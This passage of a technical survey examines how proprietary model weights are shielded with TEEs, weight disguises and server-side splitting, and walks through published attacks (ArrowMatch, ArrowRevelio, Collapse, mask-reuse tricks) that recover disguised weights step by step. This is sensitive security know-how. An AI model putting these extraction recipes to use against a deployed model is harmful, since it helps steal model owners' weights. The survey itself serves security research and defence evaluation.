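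SOTER also combines stored vectors, but does so to catch an accelerator that returns wrong results, a method Shen and colleagues call "oblivious fingerprinting". The TEE stores ten test inputs with their correct outputs. For each inference, it combines the inputs with random coefficients into a new test input and mixes this with the real activations it sends to the GPU. It can work out the correct answer by combining the stored outputs with the same coefficients. According to Saini, Jiang and Liu, TSQP checks the GPU by the same method.

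The check works only if the attacker cannot tell which inputs are tests. But every test input is a combination of the same ten vectors, unlike real activations, so the attacker can identify the tests by comparing two recordings. Each recording captures everything the TEE sends during a separate group of a dozen or so inferences. Both contain the directions of the ten test vectors along with those of many unrelated activations, so the directions they share are those of the tests.

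After that, the attacker checks whether each new input lies in the shared space. If it does, the GPU returns the correct result. The attacker can alter the result for any other input without being caught. They never have to send the TEE an artificial activation, so watching for strange queries would not reveal the attack.

In the simulation, this worked every time once each recording covered at least ten inferences. Saini, Jiang and Liu drew the real activations at random from a normal distribution. Activations from a working model resemble one another more than these random draws do, so two recordings might share other directions. An attacker might then need more data to pick out the tests.

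Slalom's check, described earlier, does not have this weakness because its secret vector stays in the TEE, while SOTER has to send its test inputs to the GPU.

### Possible repairs

Storing more masks only delays the attack, because the time it takes grows in proportion to K. Saini, Jiang and Liu calculate that a TEE with 128 MB can hold at most 56 masks per layer of Llama-3-8B. To remove the weakness, K would have to equal the width of the activation, and the stored values would then take up about 1 GB per layer, more than four times the size of W. Combining a random selection of the stored masks each time does not help, because the result still lies in the space they span.

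An attacker can still recover the secret order if the TEE regularly replaces its stored masks, because the order stays the same. Suppose the TEE stores ten masks and replaces them after every 100 calls. The attacker uses about ten calls to learn each new set and the other 90 to find 90 positions, so they have the whole order after 160 replacements. Replacing the set after every ten calls would stop this, but the TEE would then compute as many mask effects as if it used a fresh mask for every call. Changing the order too would mean rewriting W on the accelerator.

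A server TEE with many gigabytes of secure memory can hold every W, but it still has to do the multiplications.

The owner's server could instead compute the effects of single-use masks and send them to the device. If the TEE and the server generate the masks from a shared secret, the server only has to send mW. For Llama-3-8B with 32-bit numbers, that is 16 KB per layer, or about half a megabyte per token. A 500-token reply would use about 260 MB, and the prompt would add to that. The device could download this data in advance, but it would stop working when the supply ran out.

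CoreGuard is much better suited to fresh masks because it needs them in only one layer. The same reply would use about 8 MB of data from a server. If the TEE computed the masks' effects itself, the 70 milliseconds that Saini, Jiang and Liu measured would apply once per token instead of 32 times. The argument that designers must reuse masks for speed is therefore weak for CoreGuard.

### What fresh masks may not protect

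Perfect masks would hide what happens between the TEE's two steps, but the attacker still sees what goes in and what finally comes out. In a Llama layer, the TEE's final result is

(aW + h)π₂ = a(Wπ₂) + (hπ₁)(π₁ᵀπ₂)

The attacker can read a, hπ₁ and the result. The two matrices that connect them, Wπ₂ and π₁ᵀπ₂, never change. Recovering these matrices is the linear problem from the section on the boundary, with 14,336 + 4,096 = 18,432 inputs. About that many independent tokens of ordinary text should be enough to solve it, and the same text would work for every layer. The attacker could then reproduce the TEE's computation without knowing any of the masks or secret permutations.

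Li and colleagues argue that if an attacker learned a product of this kind, separating the secret order from W would be as hard as solving Learning with Errors. But the attacker can use the product without separating them. Li and colleagues also leave out the modulus, and Learning with Errors is hard largely because numbers wrap around when they reach it. Without the modulus, standard methods for fitting equations to noisy data can solve the problem.

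There is some evidence that these locks hold. For CoreGuard, Li and colleagues trained a new feed-forward block on the recorded inputs and outputs of the original block and the TEE together. With Llama-3-8B, the resulting model answered 6.81% of reading-comprehension questions correctly, compared with 9.71% for the black-box copy and 75.91% with no protection. However, if the replacement block had the usual structure, it added h back in its old order and would have had to learn to correct this. Solving for the two matrices directly avoids that difficulty. Nobody seems to have tried this on either design, and testing it before relying on one of these locks would take little effort.

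## How disguised weights have been recovered

The mask-reuse attack on TransLinkGuard sends artificial activations to the TEE. Most attacks on disguised weights need less access. The attacker copies the matrices from the accelerator and compares them with the public checkpoint that the victim model started from. Since 2025, researchers have published three attacks of this kind and two new disguises meant to stop them.

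### Matching columns by angle

A column of a weight matrix can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. Scaling the column changes the arrow's length, and reordering the columns changes its position in the matrix, but neither changes its direction. Fine-tuning changes the direction only slightly. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang and colleagues used these facts to undo the scaling and reordering with an attack they call ArrowMatch.

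Suppose two columns of a public layer are (4, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2), and private training changes them to (4, 1.1, 2) and (1.1, 3, 2). The TEE scales them by 2 and 5 and swaps them, so the accelerator holds (5.5, 15, 10) and (8, 2.2, 4). The attacker measures the angle between each disguised column and each public one.

| Disguised column | Angle to public (4, 1, 2) | Angle to public (1, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
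| (5.5, 15, 10) | 48.7° | 1.5° |
| (8, 2.2, 4) | 1.2° | 49.0° |

The attacker reads the original order from the two small angles. To undo the scaling, the attacker shrinks each column to the length of its public partner, which turns (5.5, 15, 10) into about (1.09, 2.98, 1.99). The result is much closer to the private column, (1.1, 3, 2), than the public column is. The attacker then corrects the remaining errors in length by fine-tuning the rebuilt model on a few labels from the victim, within the usual 1% limit.

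The match is even clearer in a real model. Wang and colleagues measured cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two columns, for three models and four datasets. On average, a fine-tuned column was 0.0006 (about 2 degrees) from its own public version and 0.80 (about 78 degrees) from the next closest public column. Unrelated columns are nearly always close to perpendicular in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the attacker would start to confuse columns only if fine-tuning turned them far more than it does.

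### ArrowMatch against five defences

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ShadowNet and Tempo, a scheme that scales and shuffles weights. The target models were BERT, an image transformer and two sizes of GPT-2, the larger with 1.5 billion weights. Over seven datasets, the stolen copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies made with the whole model hidden, compared with 1.70 times when the weights had no protection. The attack therefore recovered about 96% of the accuracy advantage that an attacker would gain from unprotected weights. It matched columns and recovered their lengths, each with more than 98% accuracy.

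The result for TSQP is the most surprising, because its designers train the model to differ from the public one. But the model also has to stay accurate, which limits how far training can move the weights. ShadowNet's dense mask didn't stop the attack either. Wang and colleagues say that such operations are easy to remove or convert into scaling and reordering.

They left out GroupCover because of its heavy overhead, so the experiment provides no evidence about schemes that mix columns together.

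### Turning the columns with one secret vector

To stop ArrowMatch, a disguise has to turn the columns, and the TEE still has to recover the layer's output cheaply. ArrowCloak, Wang and colleagues' own defence, does this with a single secret vector v, which the TEE builds by adding up multiples of the layer's columns:

v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ

Each column wᵢ then becomes

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers, and the TEE shuffles the results. To recover the output for an input X, it puts the columns back in order, subtracts qᵢ(Xv) and divides by pᵢ. The only new product involving the input is Xv, which takes 4,096 multiplications for one token in a layer 4,096 wide.

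In the example, suppose the two columns belong to a larger layer and v is (0, 0, 10). The TEE adds 4v to the first disguised column and 7v to the second, giving (5.5, 15, 50) and (8, 2.2, 74). The first is now 40 degrees from the public column (1, 3, 2) and 55 degrees from (4, 1, 2). The second is 54 degrees from (1, 3, 2) and 58 degrees from (4, 1, 2). ArrowMatch would therefore pair both columns with (1, 3, 2) and get the second one wrong.

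With ArrowCloak in place, ArrowMatch did only 10% better than an attacker who saw nothing but labels. Inference on an SGX machine was 2.83 times faster than running the whole model in the enclave. The security result comes from testing an attack that ArrowCloak was built to stop. For untried attacks, Wang and colleagues relied on a mathematical argument.

### The dispute over Learning with Errors

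Learning with Errors (LWE) is the problem of finding a secret matrix S from two public matrices, A and B, when

B = AS + E (mod q)

E contains small random errors, and "mod q" means that numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach q. Solving for S would be routine without the errors, but cryptographers believe that no efficient method exists when the errors and q are suitably chosen.

Wang and colleagues noticed that ArrowCloak satisfies an equation of the same shape:

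public weights = disguised weights × inverse of the disguise + (public weights − private weights)

The inverse of the disguise takes the place of the secret S, and the changes made by fine-tuning take the place of the errors E. The paper concludes that anyone trying to recover the disguise has to solve a learning with errors (LWE) problem.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu and colleagues, August 2026) gives several reasons why ArrowCloak's resemblance to LWE doesn't prove that it is hard to break. The most basic is that a proof would have to show that a method for breaking ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues showed only that ArrowCloak can be written to look like LWE, and easy problems can also look like special cases of hard ones. For example, factoring is hard in general, but finding a factor of an even number is easy because 2 is always one.

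The arithmetic is also faulty. LWE uses whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues multiply every matrix by the same power of two and round. This scales the product AS twice and the other terms once. For example, multiplying each number in 6 = 2 × 2.5 + 1 by 10 gives 60 on the left and 20 × 25 + 10 = 510 on the right. Wrapping around at q does not generally fix the mismatch, and no step in the argument rescales the product.

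The third objection is that ArrowCloak doesn't meet the randomness assumptions of standard LWE, in which the entries of A are uniformly random and the errors are independent of A. In ArrowCloak, the disguised weights and the fine-tuning changes are related because both depend on the private weights. The secret is also constrained by the very particular structure of the disguise.

Wang and colleagues had checked the errors only in isolation. They found no evidence against a normal distribution, and the spread of the errors exceeded the threshold they took from LWE. When Liu and colleagues repeated the checks, every layer exceeded the threshold, but BERT was the only model whose errors were normally distributed in every layer. In an image transformer trained on CIFAR100, one of the 48 layers passed the normality check. The threshold is a weak test because multiplying the weights by a larger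 power of two increases the spread by the same factor.

Chiang, Zingg and colleagues had already criticised the LWE claim in Appendix F of *MOSAIC*, a preprint released on 31 July 2026. According to Liu and colleagues, they replaced the fine-tuning changes with fresh, independent normal noise and pointed out that the results are distinguishable from the real ones. A proof based on independent noise therefore does not carry over to ArrowCloak. Chiang and colleagues did not turn this into a method for recovering weights.

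*MOSAIC* also proposes its own way to outsource a model's computation. zkSecurity describes it as masked matrix multiplication for transformers with about 70 billion weights, with security based on LWE and a related problem, Learning Parity with Noise. Its accuracy is reportedly close to ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. A mask of this kind could in principle look random and still take little computation to remove, if it combines a product of thin matrices with small errors and wraps around at q. ArrowCloak's mask uses thin matrices but lacks the small errors and the wraparound.

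Speed is still a concern. *Maverick* (2026) describes a protocol for delegating a language model's linear operations while keeping the input private, and reports generating tokens 10 to 12 times faster than *MOSAIC*. That comparison is for a data centre with masks prepared in advance, so it is weak evidence of how well either system would perform on a phone or hide a company's weights there.

### Removing the shared direction

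Besides the flaw in the proof, Liu and colleagues found a practical attack, ArrowRevelio, which relies on ArrowCloak adding multiples of the same vector v to every column.

The attacker first estimates the direction of v from the disguised matrix alone. They subtract the average column from every column, then use a singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the columns vary most. The TEE adds a different multiple of v to each column, and v is long because it is the sum of many columns, so this direction is almost exactly that of v. In the three models that Liu and colleagues measured, the estimate was at most 0.032 degrees off. A mask strong enough to change the direction of every column therefore also stands out from the weights.

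Next, the attacker removes that direction from both the disguised and the public columns. In the example, v points along the third entry, so the attacker drops that entry. The disguised columns become (5.5, 15) and (8, 2.2), and the public ones become (4, 1) and (1, 3). The columns in each correct pair are now less than 2 degrees apart, compared with about 56 degrees for the wrong pairs.

The attacker then matches the columns by angle, as in ArrowMatch, but chooses the best one-to-one pairing for the whole matrix at once, so that no two disguised columns are matched to the same public column.

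Finally, they work out how much of each disguised column is the mask. They look for the numbers p and b that bring

p × public column + b × mask direction

as close as possible to the disguised column, then subtract the mask part and divide by p. For (5.5, 15, 50), the best fit has p = 5.05 and b = 39.9, which gives a rebuilt column of about (1.09, 2.97, 2.00).

The third entry of the rebuilt column is exactly the public value. The attacker cannot separate the private weights from the mask along the mask direction, so the fit uses the checkpoint's value there. The rebuilt column keeps the changes made by private training in every other direction, so losing one direction out of 768 makes little difference.

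Liu and colleagues tried the attack on six combinations of model and task and correctly matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns. The table shows the four combinations that have a standard score. For the medical images, the score is Dice, which measures how well the area the model marks overlaps the correct one.

| Model and task | Columns matched | Victim's score | Rebuilt model's score | Agreement between the two |
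|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformer, CIFAR100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 100.00% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100.00% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| Image transformer, outlining polyps | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The other two victims were versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned to draw jewellery and emoji. With the same prompts and random seeds, the rebuilt emoji model drew the same main subjects as the victim but differed in details such as accessories and backgrounds.

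The attacker in these tests made no queries to the victim and had no labelled data. The whole attack on BERT took less than 12 seconds. Liu and colleagues also built a victim whose fine-tuning changes were normally distributed, as the LWE argument assumes, and still matched 99.91% of its columns, so meeting that assumption did not protect ArrowCloak from this attack.

### Adding more secret directions

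An obvious fix is to use several secret vectors instead of one. If the TEE uses r of them, the mask has rank r, and the attacker has to find and remove r directions. Liu and colleagues tested this with BERT on SST-2, where each masked column has 768 dimensions. The table's last column compares the arithmetic for removing the mask with that for running all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

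| Mask rank | Columns matched | Agreement with the victim | TEE arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100.00% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100.00% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100.00% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker could work out the mask's rank from the disguised columns, which vary strongly along the mask's directions and much less along the others. Counting the strong directions gave the correct rank in every layer at every rank tested.

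Raising the rank of the mask protects the model's behavior but does not hide the order of its columns. At rank 512, the rebuilt columns take two thirds of their dimensions from the public checkpoint, and the copy agrees with the victim model no more often than chance on a two-label task. But at that rank, the TEE does as much arithmetic to remove the mask as it would to run the layers itself, so the owner gains nothing from the accelerator.

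The copies remained good at the lower ranks, which might still save time. The protection is probably also weaker than these figures suggest, because ArrowRevelio uses no labels. An attacker could fine-tune the partly rebuilt model on a few hundred of the victim model's answers, as ArrowMatch does.

### Comparing refreshed copies

ArrowRevelio needs only one disguised copy of each matrix. Collapse, an attack by Zhou and colleagues (September 2026), exploits the frequent key changes an owner might make to limit the damage. It targets the combined disguise that includes all four lightweight operations, and therefore every scheme built from them. It assumes that the TEE keeps the sparse mask fixed and refreshes the low-rank mask, the scaling and the order.

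Each low-rank mask hides only a few directions, and the next mask hides different ones, so the part of a column hidden in one refreshed copy, or view, is visible in another. The attacker cannot subtract one view from the other because their columns are in different orders and have different lengths. Collapse deals with these problems in three stages.

To put the views in the same order, the attacker takes a group of columns from each of two views and counts the independent directions in the two groups combined. Suppose each group has 32 columns and each view's mask has rank 2. If both groups come from the same 32 private columns, they contain 32 private directions and four mask directions, for a total of 36. If the groups share only 30 private columns, they contain 34 private directions and the total is 38. Scaling and reordering do not affect this count.

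The attacker starts with two random groups of columns and swaps columns one at a time, keeping each swap that increases the overlap, until the groups match completely. The attacker then removes one column from each group. If the remaining groups still match, the two removed columns are partners, meaning they came from the same private column. To pair the rest of the matrix, the attacker adds one column to each group and counts the overlap again.

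**Removing the low-rank masks.** This stage needs four views, which the attacker treats as two pairs. From each pair, the attacker takes two separate blocks of columns. Each pair's two blocks contain different private columns but the same mask directions, so the directions they share are those of the masks.

Now consider one private column as it appears in a view from each pair. After the masks are gone, the two versions should differ only in length:

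first version − its mask = length ratio × (second version − its mask)

With rank-2 masks, this leaves nine unknowns for each column, and a layer 768 wide supplies 768 equations. Solving them gives the whole column, including the part that lay along the mask. The refreshed keys make it unnecessary to fill in that part from the public checkpoint, as ArrowRevelio had to.

The columns are still in a secret order, with secret lengths and a few entries altered by the sparse mask. The attacker finds the order by measuring the angles between these columns and the public checkpoint's, as in ArrowMatch, and estimates each column's length from the matching public column. Entries unusually far from their public values were probably altered by the mask, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the model on a small set of labels.

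Zhou and colleagues tested each stage of the attack on BERT. It put all the columns in the right order, recovered the low-rank masks with 99.97% similarity, and found 99.22% of the entries that the sparse mask had changed.

They then attacked five published schemes (NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak) and the combined disguise, using four models and four datasets. Copies stolen from the published schemes had average accuracies between 90.3% and 90.6%, compared with 91.1% for the unshielded model and 62.5% for the black-box copy. Their relative accuracy was 1.45×, against 1.46× with no protection. The combined disguise protected the models hardly any better, with an average accuracy of 90.0% for the stolen copies. Xiong and colleagues had reported a score of 0.94× for copies stolen from LoRO.

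With only one seed, the small differences between schemes are not meaningful. Some stolen copies scored slightly higher than the unshielded model. But the attack beat the black-box copy for every scheme and model, by nearly 28 points on average, so chance is very unlikely to explain the main result. A more important limitation is that Zhou and colleagues attacked only each scheme's weight disguise, not the complete system with its other protections.

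An owner could also refresh the sparse mask. Zhou and colleagues describe how an attacker might respond by repeating the direction count on small random sets of rows, most of which would miss the altered entries. They give no experimental results for this version.

If the owner never changed the keys, Collapse would not have the four views it uses, but ArrowRevelio would still work against ArrowCloak, because it needs only one copy. ArrowMatch also needs only one copy for schemes that just scale or reorder the weights.

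### What the attacker can do without the checkpoint

All three attacks use the public checkpoint, but they do not need it for every step.

| Step | Attack | Needs the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Find the directions of a shared mask | ArrowRevelio | No |
| Put refreshed copies in the same order | Collapse | No |
| Remove low-rank masks using four copies | Collapse | No |
| Find the original order of the columns | All three | Yes |
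| Estimate the original lengths | All three | Yes |
| Separate a mask from the weights in one copy | ArrowRevelio | Yes |
| Find the entries changed by a sparse mask | Collapse | Yes |

The checkpoint has to be the one the victim started from. When Liu and colleagues gave ArrowRevelio a GPT-2 model that another team had trained independently, it matched 0.09% of the columns, about as many as guessing would. The rebuilt model's accuracy fell to 51.83% on a task where guessing gives about 50%.

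An attacker can find the right checkpoint fairly easily by trying each public model of the right shape and checking how clearly its columns match. Liu and colleagues measured this by the average difference between a column's best and second-best match, which was 0.80 for the true starting point and 0.01 for the other model.

A company that trained its own base model and never published it is therefore much safer from these attacks. The attacker could still strip off low-rank masks, but would not know the columns' original order or lengths.

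Whether that is enough depends on the rest of the system. If the TEE reuses its activation masks, an attacker may be able to find a secret order without any checkpoint, as happened with the TransLinkGuard-like system. If the layer's inputs and outputs are readable at the boundary, the attacker could multiply the recorded inputs by each unmasked column and check which output the result fits. Nobody seems to have combined this step with Collapse, but the calculation is simple.

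### Mixing columns and rows

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all assume that each disguised column, apart from the mask, comes from one private column. Zhou and colleagues' own defence breaks this assumption by mixing columns in secret pairs. It also mixes rows in secret pairs, which changes the entries within every column, and it keeps the sparse and low-rank masks. In their prototype, the whole process took 903 milliseconds for one transformer block of BERT, about the same as ArrowCloak's 923.

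Collapse's average of 1.00× against this defence was measured with an attack that had not been adapted to it, and Zhou and colleagues leave attacks on the mixing to future work. ArrowCloak had an equally reassuring result against ArrowMatch before Liu and colleagues looked for a weakness in ArrowCloak.

An adapted attack has an obvious place to start. Let M be the secret row mixing and N the secret column mixing. Leaving aside the masks, and because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly,

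M × disguised weights ≈ public weights × N

The attacker knows both weight matrices, and the equation is linear in M and N. Almost all the entries of M and N are zero, because each row or column is mixed with only one other. For a layer 768 wide, the equation gives 589,824 conditions on about 3,000 non-zero numbers. The attacker doesn't know where those numbers are, and the masks and the fine-tuning changes add noise, so finding them may still be hard. Until someone has seriously tried, an owner has little reason to trust this disguise more than earlier ones.

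## Keeping part of the model on a server

Weight obfuscation leaves the private weights on the customer's device, where attackers can try to undo the obfuscation. An owner can avoid this by keeping those weights only on a server.

A server has far more memory than a phone's TEE and its own fast chips, so the owner can hide whole layers at full precision. The customer also has no physical access to the server, which rules out physical attacks. But the device must contact the server for every token it generates, so the model cannot run offline.

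The server also lets the owner count requests, log unusual ones and cut off a customer at once. These controls matter because, according to *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), there is no known rigorous defence against copying a model from its answers, only ad hoc measures such as rate limits and noisy replies. A thief who needs 50,000 answers but may send only 1,000 requests a day has to wait 50 days or open more accounts.

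Restricting what the server returns may help less than it seems. Some companies return only a summary of their model's reasoning, but *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that copies trained on expanded versions of these summaries still beat copies trained without them. It also found that some defences appeared to work until the copy went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

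### One exchange or thirty-two

Suppose a round trip to the server takes 20 milliseconds. If the owner hides something in each of a model's 32 layers, the network delay for each token is

32 × 20 ms = 640 ms

If each exchange with the server takes 20 ms, a design that needs one exchange per token adds 10 seconds of network delay to a 500-token reply. A design that needs an exchange at every layer of a 32-layer model adds more than five minutes. The exchanges cannot overlap, because each layer needs the previous layer's result and each new token depends on the one before. The prompt adds less delay per token because all its tokens can be sent together.

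An owner who wants a usable speed will therefore choose consecutive layers to keep on the server. The device then sends the server one message and gets one back. It has access to what enters and leaves this block of layers, but never to the activations inside it.

| Layers on the server | The device sends | The server returns | What a thief can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The text | An activation | The block's output for any text |
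| Middle | An activation | An activation | Both sides of the block |
| Last | An activation | The next token | The block's input and one token |

A thief can train a replacement for the block on these recordings, and hiding the last layers gives them the least to work with.

The choice of which layers to keep on the server also affects the user's privacy. If the server runs the first layers, the model's owner receives the user's text. Running those layers on the device and sending activations instead does not fully solve this, since *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) reports that attackers have reconstructed private data from activations alone. *NOIR* (2026) gives the client the first and last few blocks of an open model and keeps the middle in the cloud, so that neither the prompt nor the generated code leaves the client in readable form, and it adds further protection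 for the activations. It is designed to protect the client's code rather than the model's weights, which are already public.

### Early layers against late layers

Huang, Li and colleagues tested which layers of a language model are hardest to replace (*Position*, 2024; later published as *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, 2025). Their design, SOLID, keeps the hidden layers in secure hardware at the customer's site so that the customer can fine-tune the rest, but the same question applies when the hidden layers are on a server.

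The attacker knew the model's architecture and had all the exposed weights. They gave the layers they could not see random weights, then trained the copy on 51,000 questions and instructions paired with the victim's answers. The table shows the copy's score as a share of the victim's, averaged over a range of benchmarks.

| Model | Early layers hidden | Last layer hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
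| Llama2-70B | 21.9% | 77.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 25.3% | 86.5% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 73.7% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 23.9% | 88.9% | 22.4% |

Hiding one or two early layers resisted extraction as well as hiding the whole model. The copies' scores of around 22% overstate their ability, because the points come largely from multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points, and the copies scored zero at writing code.

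The comparison is slightly uneven for Llama2-70B and Phi-2, where SOLID compared hiding two early layers with hiding one late layer. But in the other two models it compared one early layer with one late layer, and the gap was just as wide. In Llama2-7B, hiding any single layer before about the fourteenth gave similar protection. In Phi-2, only the first two layers did, so an owner would have to find the right position for each model.

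These results seem to contradict the tests on image classifiers, in which hiding the first four layers gave almost no protection. The attackers' starting points probably explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues replaced the hidden layers with layers from a public checkpoint, while Huang and colleagues used random weights. Hiding early layers may therefore protect a base model that its owner never published, but it would probably give little protection to a fine-tuned version of an open model.

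In one test on Llama2-70B, the attacker trained the replacement directly on the hidden layers' recorded outputs, but the copy reached only 22.4%. This is some evidence that the layers are hard to learn. Two of them hold about 1.7 billion weights, far more than the adapters that Xie and colleagues copied from a single batch. The low result could also mean that the training method was poorly suited to the task. None of the attacks added a reinforcement learning stage.

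Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They prove that in a simplified, infinitely deep transformer, replacing an early layer with random weights makes every token's activation a multiple of the same vector, so the network can no longer tell words apart. But the theorem applies to weights drawn from any continuous distribution, including one concentrated extremely close to the true weights, so it implies that even a nearly perfect copy would fail. In a real network, which has a finite number of layers, a small enough error in the weights causes only a small error in the output, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

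### Splitting each matrix with SLIP

SLIP hides part of a matrix instead of a whole layer. It writes each chosen matrix as a sum:

W = W_server + W_device

A singular value decomposition breaks W into simple components, ordered by size. The server keeps the largest *k* of them, and the device gets the rest. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has two components. The server keeps the larger, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and the device gets the smaller, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the input (1, 2), the server computes (6, 6) and the device (−1, 1), which add up to the correct answer, (5, 7).

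The server does little of the work. If it holds 50 components of a matrix 4,096 wide, it does 409,600 multiplications per token, compared with 16.8 million for the whole matrix.

Refael and colleagues show that keeping only one component on the server is unsafe. The components point in perpendicular directions, so a thief can work out the missing direction from the exposed ones. In the example, the device's matrix contains only multiples of (1, −1), so the missing direction must be (1, 1), and the thief lacks only the component's size.

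The same geometry weakens the split when *k* is larger. With 50 hidden components in a square matrix, the exposed part reveals the two 50-dimensional spaces they occupy. That leaves 50 × 50 = 2,500 unknown numbers, however wide the matrix is. Refael and colleagues instead count the unknowns as the width minus *k* plus 1, which still gives only 4,047. Rounding the exposed weights would make the two spaces less exact, and the thief would still have to find the missing numbers. Refael and colleagues did not try an obvious attack, which is to train only those numbers on the victim's answers.

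### How SLIP's designers tested it

The first experiments measured the damage from missing components. For some types of layer, removing fewer than ten components in a single block raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from about 10 to thousands. Skipping whole early blocks did more damage than skipping late ones.

Damage of this kind does not show that the hidden part is hard to replace. If the victim started from a public checkpoint, a thief could probably copy the missing components from it, as with the scheme that hides the largest weights.

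In the more relevant recovery test, Refael and colleagues removed components from Phi-2 and fine-tuned the exposed part with LoRA for ten passes over a public set of instructions. The model did not recover when the device held between 92% and 97.5% of the weights. However, this attacker used neither the victim's answers nor the original checkpoint, so the test is much weaker than the three-phase attack.

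### What the proof covers

SLIP protects the exchange with one-time pads, as Slalom does, but with the server doing the TEE's job. Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, prove that the masked messages look like random numbers to the device. They also use Slalom's random check to catch a device that returns false results. With *L* layers, arithmetic modulo a prime *p* and *c* secret check vectors per layer, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most

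L / pᶜ

For 224 layers, a prime near 2.1 billion and one check vector, this is less than one in nine million.

The proof assumes that the split is "safe", meaning that the exposed weights help a thief no more than the model's answers do (the black-box baseline). This assumption is the part most open to doubt. Refael and colleagues call it a hypothesis that every language model has a safe split.

Their full procedure also differs from the one in the proof. Jain and colleagues treat a network in which every layer is split, so the device never sees an unmasked intermediate activation. SLIP splits only some layers and returns a plain activation to the device whenever the next layer is unsplit. If a single split matrix sits between two ordinary layers, the device sees its input and output and can often solve for the weights. Splitting several blocks in a row makes this harder.

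A server could instead shuffle its results before returning them, which takes less work than masking. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) attacks SAFHIRE, a protocol that does this. If a client sends (1, 0, 0) and the relevant column of weights is (3, −1, 2), the server might return (2, 3, −1). The client learns the column's weights but not their order. In simulations, this was enough to identify a model and trace it to the model it came from.

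### SLIP's speed and its masks

Refael and colleagues estimated SLIP's speed for a simplified version of Llama2 with 70 of its 224 matrices split. They put the total at 222 milliseconds, of which data transfer took 71.31. But with their figures of 35 milliseconds' delay each way and 25 MB per second, one round trip carrying a single token's activations takes

2 × 35 + 1.31 = 71.31 ms

The estimate therefore seems to count one round trip instead of 70, which would take about 5 seconds. In a real transformer, some matrices share an input, so ten split blocks might need only 40 trips, or nearly 3 seconds per token. SLIP would be much faster if the protected part ran in a TEE on the same machine.

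The estimate also puts the server's share of the arithmetic at 1.5%, but that excludes preparing fresh masks. Preparing them for 70 of 224 matrices adds computation equal to about 31% of the model's arithmetic, although the server can do this in advance.

In the calculation, the server instead combines 50 "sampled noise vectors" to make each mask. If those vectors come from a fixed stored set, the masks have the same weakness that exposed the secret order in the TransLinkGuard-like system. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* lists SLIP among the systems that mask data in this general way, but demonstrates its attacks on other systems.

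### Offsite-tuning

*Offsite-Tuning* (2023) avoids the exchange for every token by dividing the work of fine-tuning instead of inference. The owner sends the customer a trainable adapter and an emulator, a compressed stand-in for the rest of the model. The customer uses the emulator to train the adapter on private data, then returns the adapter to the owner, who inserts it into the full model. This keeps the customer's data on the device and the owner's full weights on the server.

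The emulator has to be good enough to train with but not good enough to replace the original. The paper's evidence for this is that the adapter works better in the full model than with the emulator. But the customer can still keep the emulator and its trained adapter, which may be valuable because this smaller model beat the untuned original on the tasks tested. For one model, the original averaged 41.9% over eight tasks before any tuning, while the emulator with a trained adapter averaged 45.4%. For a second model, the averages were 42.5% and 46.6%.

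The gap between the two versions is also weak evidence of how well a determined thief would do, because the thief could train the emulator further on the full model's answers. Offsite-tuning does not protect a model that runs on the customer's device, because the finished model stays with the owner.

### Compared with ordinary cloud inference

If the device has to contact the server for every token, the owner could run the whole model on the server instead. An ordinary cloud service receives the prompt once, generates the reply and streams it back, so the network delay is roughly one 20-millisecond round trip. A split model with one hidden block needs a round trip for each token, which adds 10 seconds to a 500-token reply.

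Splitting the model reduces the owner's computation. If the server runs two of Llama2-70B's 80 layers, it does about a fortieth of the work. SLIP with fresh masks saves less, since the server would still do about a third of the work. Keeping the middle of the model in the cloud, as *NOIR* does, saves the owner very little.

The customer runs the rest of the model, which in the Llama2-70B example requires hardware that can hold about 68 billion weights. That might suit a bank with its own machines, but not someone with a phone. Refael and colleagues suggest using SLIP for jobs such as indexing documents, where nobody is waiting for each word. An image classifier is also a better candidate than a chatbot, because it needs only one exchange with the server per picture if the layers kept there are consecutive.

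## What splitting costs in time and memory

Hiding part of a model in the device's own TEE avoids the network, so each exchange takes a fraction of a millisecond instead of 20 milliseconds. But for every protected layer, the device still has to disguise data, transfer it and recover the result. On a machine with a fast GPU, these steps usually take much longer than the layer's multiplication.

### One transformer block, phase by phase

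Zhou and colleagues timed each phase for one block of BERT under ArrowCloak, which masks, scales and shuffles the weights.

| Phase | Attention | Feed-forward | Both | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising the weights in the TEE | 24.2 ms | 42.4 ms | 66.5 ms | 7% |
| Computing on the GPU | 5.5 ms | 0.6 ms | 6.1 ms | 0.7% |
| Transfer | 251.0 ms | 138.6 ms | 389.6 ms | 42% |
| Recovering the result in the TEE | 313.9 ms | 146.6 ms | 460.6 ms | 50% |
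| Total | 594.6 ms | 328.2 ms | 922.8 ms | 100% |

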